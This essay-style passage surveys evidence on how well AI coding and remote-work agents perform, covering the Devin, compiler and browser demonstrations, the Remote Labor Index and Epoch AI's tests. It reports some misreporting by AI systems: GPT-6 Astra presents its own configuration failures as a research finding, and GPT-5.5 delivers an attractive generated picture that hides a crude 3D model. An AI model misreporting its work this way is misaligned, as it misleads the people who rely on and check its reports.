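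Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of these marketplaces. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people needed longer to find them.

These are trends over time with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the study of developers. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as the wholesaler's order system, which will never have many ratings even though its clerks will use it all day.

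### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

AI companies are unusual because their software is itself AI, and they can measure how quickly it improves. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing it. One complicated conversion of old code went six times faster than a year before.

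In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the laboratory's own index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

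Within seven weeks, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next models.

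Both statements could be true. Suppose an index of ability has been rising by ten points a year, and each further point takes more work than the last. Without AI, the laboratory might have gained only seven points this year, but with AI it gains ten again. AI would then account for three tenths of the year's progress, even though progress had not sped up. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, because nobody can observe how much the laboratory would have gained without AI.

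The statements also had different purposes. Rapid self-improvement is a risk to assess in a safety report, but it can sound like an achievement in an interview. More frequent launches would not settle the question, because each one could bring a smaller improvement.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an outside measure, gives some support to the October statement. The best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning. The faster pace began with the introduction of reasoning models, when AI wrote only about a quarter of Google's new code.

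Anthropic's experience appears to have been different, since METR assessed its models' recent progress at about twice the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. If both companies' accounts are right, the amount of AI-written code is a poor guide to how much faster a laboratory advances.

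### Larger or better work

The number of completed issues could stay flat while the amount of work in a typical issue grew. With an agent, the wholesaler's developers might replace an entire order screen where they would once have corrected one field.

Chen and Stratton tested this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after adoption, so firms do not seem to have moved to larger tasks. This is good evidence against the objection with respect to task size.

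It is weaker evidence about quality, because two teams can complete the same request with screens of very different quality. Agents might also let developers try several designs before choosing. The extra revisions and comments suggest that code was worse when it arrived at review, but it may have been as good as usual, or better, by the time it was approved. Records of faults and users' satisfaction would help settle this. Neither study measured quality directly, though Demirer and colleagues could draw some conclusions from the ratings and downloads of new apps.

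Jellyfish's records also leave out useful work that nobody logs as an issue, such as small programs that office staff get an agent to write.

### More time to adjust

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI followed a J-curve, with losses at first and gains later. The early losses were concentrated in older businesses. If software firms follow the same path, they should finish more work the longer they have used AI, and young firms should benefit sooner.

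The records are too short to test this properly. GitHub launched the first widely used coding agent in February 2025, so few firms can have had one for much more than a year by March 2026. The 12% ceiling therefore applies to an early period, and First Boston's experience with its CASE tool shows that a second year can be very different. The increase in releases in the GitHub study also grew gradually over 30 weeks and may not have peaked.

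There is some evidence against a slow learning process, at least for individual developers, for whom better models apparently mattered more than practice. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These early adopters' gain in commits declined and then levelled off under two successive models, and rose sharply only when a better model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, had no later rise.

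However, that result is about writing code, and a firm may take longer to reorganise its reviews and planning. Based on a field experiment on company performance, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard similarly distinguishes having access to AI from knowing where in the production process to use it. To separate the effect of experience from that of better models, researchers could compare firms on the same date, when all have the same models available but some have had agents for two years and others for six months.

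### Automatic review

If people cannot review code fast enough, AI could review it instead. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an agent's useful output is the smaller of what it produces and what people have time to check. If an agent produces 100 changes a week and a reviewer can check four an hour for ten hours, only 40 are useful. A tool that doubles the reviewer's speed raises that to 80, and a review tool whose own work needs no checking removes the limit.

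Jellyfish reports a large gain from automatic review among its own developers, but those who used it may simply have divided their work into smaller pieces. Over 53 days in early 2026, the 18 developers who used a reviewing tool called Bugbot averaged 38.2 pull requests each, compared with 18.4 for the 54 who did not. Bugbot users' requests averaged 268 lines, compared with 1,481 for the others, which works out to about 10,000 lines per Bugbot user and 27,000 per non-user. The developers were also not randomly assigned to use the tool. Bugbot users received their first review sooner, but that measure counts reviews by bots, so it doesn't show that people approved the code any faster.

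Human review may not be the only obstacle to finishing more software. In Hua's study, few pull requests had approval from anyone other than their author, yet better models did not significantly increase the number merged each week. This evidence is only indirect, because all the developers already had a capable agent.

Automatic review may also just move the delay. MIT Sloan warns that when a firm speeds up one stage, manual decisions can still hold up a later one. There, Demirer advises firms to find out where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. He expects this to work where a process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

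## Can agents now do whole jobs unaided?

An agent that finished whole jobs by itself would avoid many of the delays in review and planning, because nobody would have to hand work from one stage to the next. Companies have advertised such agents since March 2024, when the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer.

### Devin's freelance job

One of Cognition's launch videos showed Devin working on a job from the freelance website Upwork. The customer wanted to run a published model that finds road damage in photographs. On screen, Devin set up the software, fixed a series of errors and produced pictures with the damage marked.

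Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went back over the job a month later. The customer had asked for instructions for running the model on a rented cloud computer, and Devin had not delivered them. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had just written. Brown got the model running with small changes to the project's own instructions, and took much less time than Devin.

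In January 2025, three people at the research company Answer.AI reported on 20 tasks they had given Devin. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet without trouble, but it failed at most of the tasks. In one case it spent more than a day trying to install several applications in a way the hosting service did not allow. The testers could find no pattern for predicting which tasks it could do.

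Devin has changed a great deal since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Devin's makers were adding that model to it in September 2026. The early results show what one demonstration left out, but they don't show how well the current product works.

### Anthropic's C compiler

By 2026 the demonstrations were far more ambitious. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The agents worked on the same code simultaneously and produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler could compile Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three processor families.

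Anthropic's charges for the model came to about $20,000, or 20 cents per line of code. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay a programmer for 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and very few people could write a compiler for Linux in that time.

The price leaves out the work of Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim in its title. Carlini first had to build the system that kept the agents working, although he did not write the compiler's code or direct the agents hour by hour. *Link* (2026), a short summary of his post, lists the system's parts as scaffolding, tests, an environment and feedback.

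One part of that system depended on GCC, an established open-source C compiler. When the agents started compiling Linux, they all ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting Linux build failed to start, the new compiler must have compiled one of its files incorrectly. Different selections exposed different faults, so the agents could work on them separately.

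This method is clever, but few projects have a finished, trusted program to check against. C also has a published standard and large collections of tests, so other people had already settled nearly every question about what the compiler should do. The wholesaler's order system has neither, so an agent working on it could not look up the missing credit rule.

The compiler could not generate the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, so it still called GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker were unreliable, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with every optimisation turned off. Outsiders soon found simpler faults, including that on some computers it could not compile a program that prints "Hello, world" because it did not find the standard files the program refers to.

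Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (discussed in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). He compared the compiler to a competent textbook version that a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project, but he thought some design choices served to pass the tests and would not generalise well. He concluded that AI had automated implementation, which makes the design and long-term care of software more important.

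Even though the agents had all this help, the compiler is strong evidence of what they can do. Linux consists of thousands of files, and a mistake in translating one of them can stop it from starting, so compiling a working Linux is a much harder test than producing an invoice that looks sensible. In 2024, Devin had trouble with a few short scripts. Less than two years later, agents kept a program of 100,000 lines coherent enough to compile Linux.

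### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026 the company behind the Cursor editor published a similar experiment in building a web browser, called FastRender. The engineer Wilson Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had produced over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Planning agents divided up the job, workers did the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would cost $1 million, so the browser may have cost far more than the compiler.

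Programmers who downloaded the code in the first days could not build it. One found no version in the project's history that compiled cleanly, and several of the project's own automatic builds had failed. Lin had accepted some of this deliberately. He told Willison in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that agents could leave small errors for others to fix soon afterwards, because they would have delayed one another if every change had to compile first. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it meant that the agents' million lines were not a working product when the public first heard of them.

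Within a week Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running. In his account, which Conffab (2026) reprinted, Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign appeared near one of them, and the tab title was garbled.

Critics also disputed whether the agents had built the browser "from scratch", because it used existing open-source components to read HTML, the language of web pages, and to arrange items in grids. Most programmers would use such components too, so the objection applies only to the description. As with C, published standards specify how a browser should behave, and Willison calls the tests that go with them the "cheat code" for a project like this.

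FastRender gives weaker evidence than the compiler because its check was weaker. A page that looks mostly right doesn't show how the browser handles payments, hostile websites or a day of ordinary use. The amount of code adds little evidence either, since a single programmer working with one agent produced a far smaller browser in a few days that month. But the demonstration did change the expectations of one informed observer, Willison, who had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He first said his forecast might have been three years too late, then on 27 January replaced it with a more demanding one, that a small team using AI would build a production-quality browser, also by 2029.

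### The Remote Labor Index

Carlini and Lin each chose a product with public standards and tests. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, instead uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. The projects include data analysis, web applications, architecture, animation, audio and product design, so the index measures remote work in general, not just programming.

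The agent receives the client's brief and files. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Human judges compare the agent's files with those of the professional who did the job. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

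| Agent or model | When it appeared | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last two scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that does not identify the judges. With 240 projects, the top score has a 95% interval of about 35% to 47% from sampling error alone, so the rise is much too large to be due to chance.

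Part of the improvement comes from better equipment rather than better models. By July 2026, agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Because agents accepted their own work too readily, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The improvement is still real, since buyers can use such equipment too.

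Measured success depends heavily on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models, but it greatly overrated newer ones.

| Model | Human judges accepted | Automatic judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and agents still do that kind of work badly. The automatic judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

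For a business, the value of an agent depends on what happens to the failures. Somebody has to check each result, since nobody knows beforehand which jobs will succeed. If a check takes *c* hours, a person would need *h* hours to do the job, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

In this example, a job takes a person 20 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes two, and failed attempts leave nothing worth keeping. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first raises the expected time to 21.5 hours. At a success rate of 15.8% the expected time falls to 18.8 hours, and at 41.3% it falls to 13.7. The agent saves time when its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the job takes a person, which is 10% here. Judged by this example, the best agents began to save time on freelance work during the first half of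 2026, although most of their attempts still failed.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to automate its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and it got one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

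In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people marked the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report would have met many of the requirements even though it was wrong.

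In the November round, the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Again, no model met the standard for employees on any task. Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

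The absence of any complete success is partly due to how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Agents will keep failing a test that drops whatever they can already do, however many tasks people hand over to them in the meantime. The sample is also small and comes from one employer.

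### Requests that leave things out

Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has produced a closer test of whole programming jobs. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 tasks by senior engineers, 38 of them in companies' private code. The requests are as vague as real ones often are, for example "Make this faster". Ten of them rest on a false assumption that the agent should notice.

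Each task has a hidden list of requirements, and an attempt passes only if it meets every essential one. More than half of the essential requirements concern something other than whether the code works, such as warning about a danger or reporting honestly what the agent checked. A password manager with every feature the client asked for can still fail because it displays the saved passwords to anyone looking at the screen.

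Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, compared with 32.2% for Fable 5.1 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The engineers had built each task around a point where a leading model failed, so the success rate on a company's ordinary requests could be higher. However, a language model marked the attempts. Marks from similar models matched engineers' marks about as often as two engineers' marks matched each other, but the Remote Labor Index gives some reason to distrust automatic judges as the work improves.

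Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on the second version of FrontierCode, a similarly strict benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin. The best agent now scores about 50% on two tests from different companies, and scores on both rose sharply within a few months.

### Three measures of one agent

An average mark of 82% and a total absence of accepted work can describe the same agent. Suppose a task has six essential requirements, and the agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It meets 90% of them on average, but the chance that it meets all six is only

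0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The average task in *sudo L7* has just over six essential requirements, so an agent that passes about half of its attempts could be missing only one in ten of these requirements.

A third measure is the length of the tasks that an agent completes, which can make the agent look even better. Here are invented results for five of the wholesaler's jobs, each with ten requirements.

| Job | Hours for a person | Requirements met | Accepted |
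|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales report | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Credit check | 2 | 9 | No |
| Order screen | 4 | 8 | No |
| Returns procedure | 8 | 9 | No |
| Conversion of old customer records | 40 | 10 | Yes |

The agent's average quality is 92%, but the wholesaler accepts two of the five jobs, or 40%. Those two jobs account for 75% of the total hours, and the longer one would take a person a week. A supplier would demonstrate the conversion, while the manager would remember the three unusable results, one of them on a two-hour job.

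METR's measure, the task length at which a model has an even chance, avoids relying on one impressive success. It works if longer tasks are harder, and in programming they generally are. A common form of the relationship is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person would need, *H* is the length at which the chance is one half, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take *b* = 1 and a department in which half the jobs need one hour and half need 32. If *H* rises from 4 hours to 16, the chance of success rises from 80% to 94% on the short jobs and from 11% to 33% on the long ones. The department can then accept 64% of the agent's work where it used to accept 46%. The length has quadrupled, but accepted jobs have risen by only two fifths.

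On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate a length for it. Agents finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly. Inferring from a week-long success that an agent could handle every shorter job would be the mistake Rodney Brooks described, treating one performance as general competence.

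### How far the gap has narrowed

Agents have narrowed the gap with professionals most on paid freelance work. The best agent fell short of the professional on more than 97% of projects in October 2025 and on about 59% by November 2026. More than half of that improvement came after September 2026. On vague requests in real code, the best agent now passes about half of its attempts. At Epoch AI, the average quality of agents' work is high, but still none of the tasks meet the employees' standard except chart-making, which Epoch no longer tests.

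This kind of progress may look sudden to users. If a task has six requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 80% to 90% doubles the share of perfect results, from 26% to 53%. Raising it to 98% brings the share to 89%. A firm could reject most of its agents' work for a year, even as they improve, and then within a few months be able to accept most of it. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow in much the same way, as agents reach an acceptable standard on one task after another.

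The agents still had human help. Carlini built the tests, the freelancers' clients wrote the briefs, and people judged the results. Amodei's Davos forecast, that AI might soon do most or all of a software engineer's tasks, has until January 2027 to come true. In the strictest programming tests, the best agent completes close to "most" of the tasks, which their makers chose to be hard. These tests do not cover finding out what the client wants, since nobody answers the agent's questions while it works.

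None of these tests is deployment either, because no client depended on the agents' work. Epoch AI's basic charts are a small exception. The organisation found in testing that an agent usually made them well enough, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.
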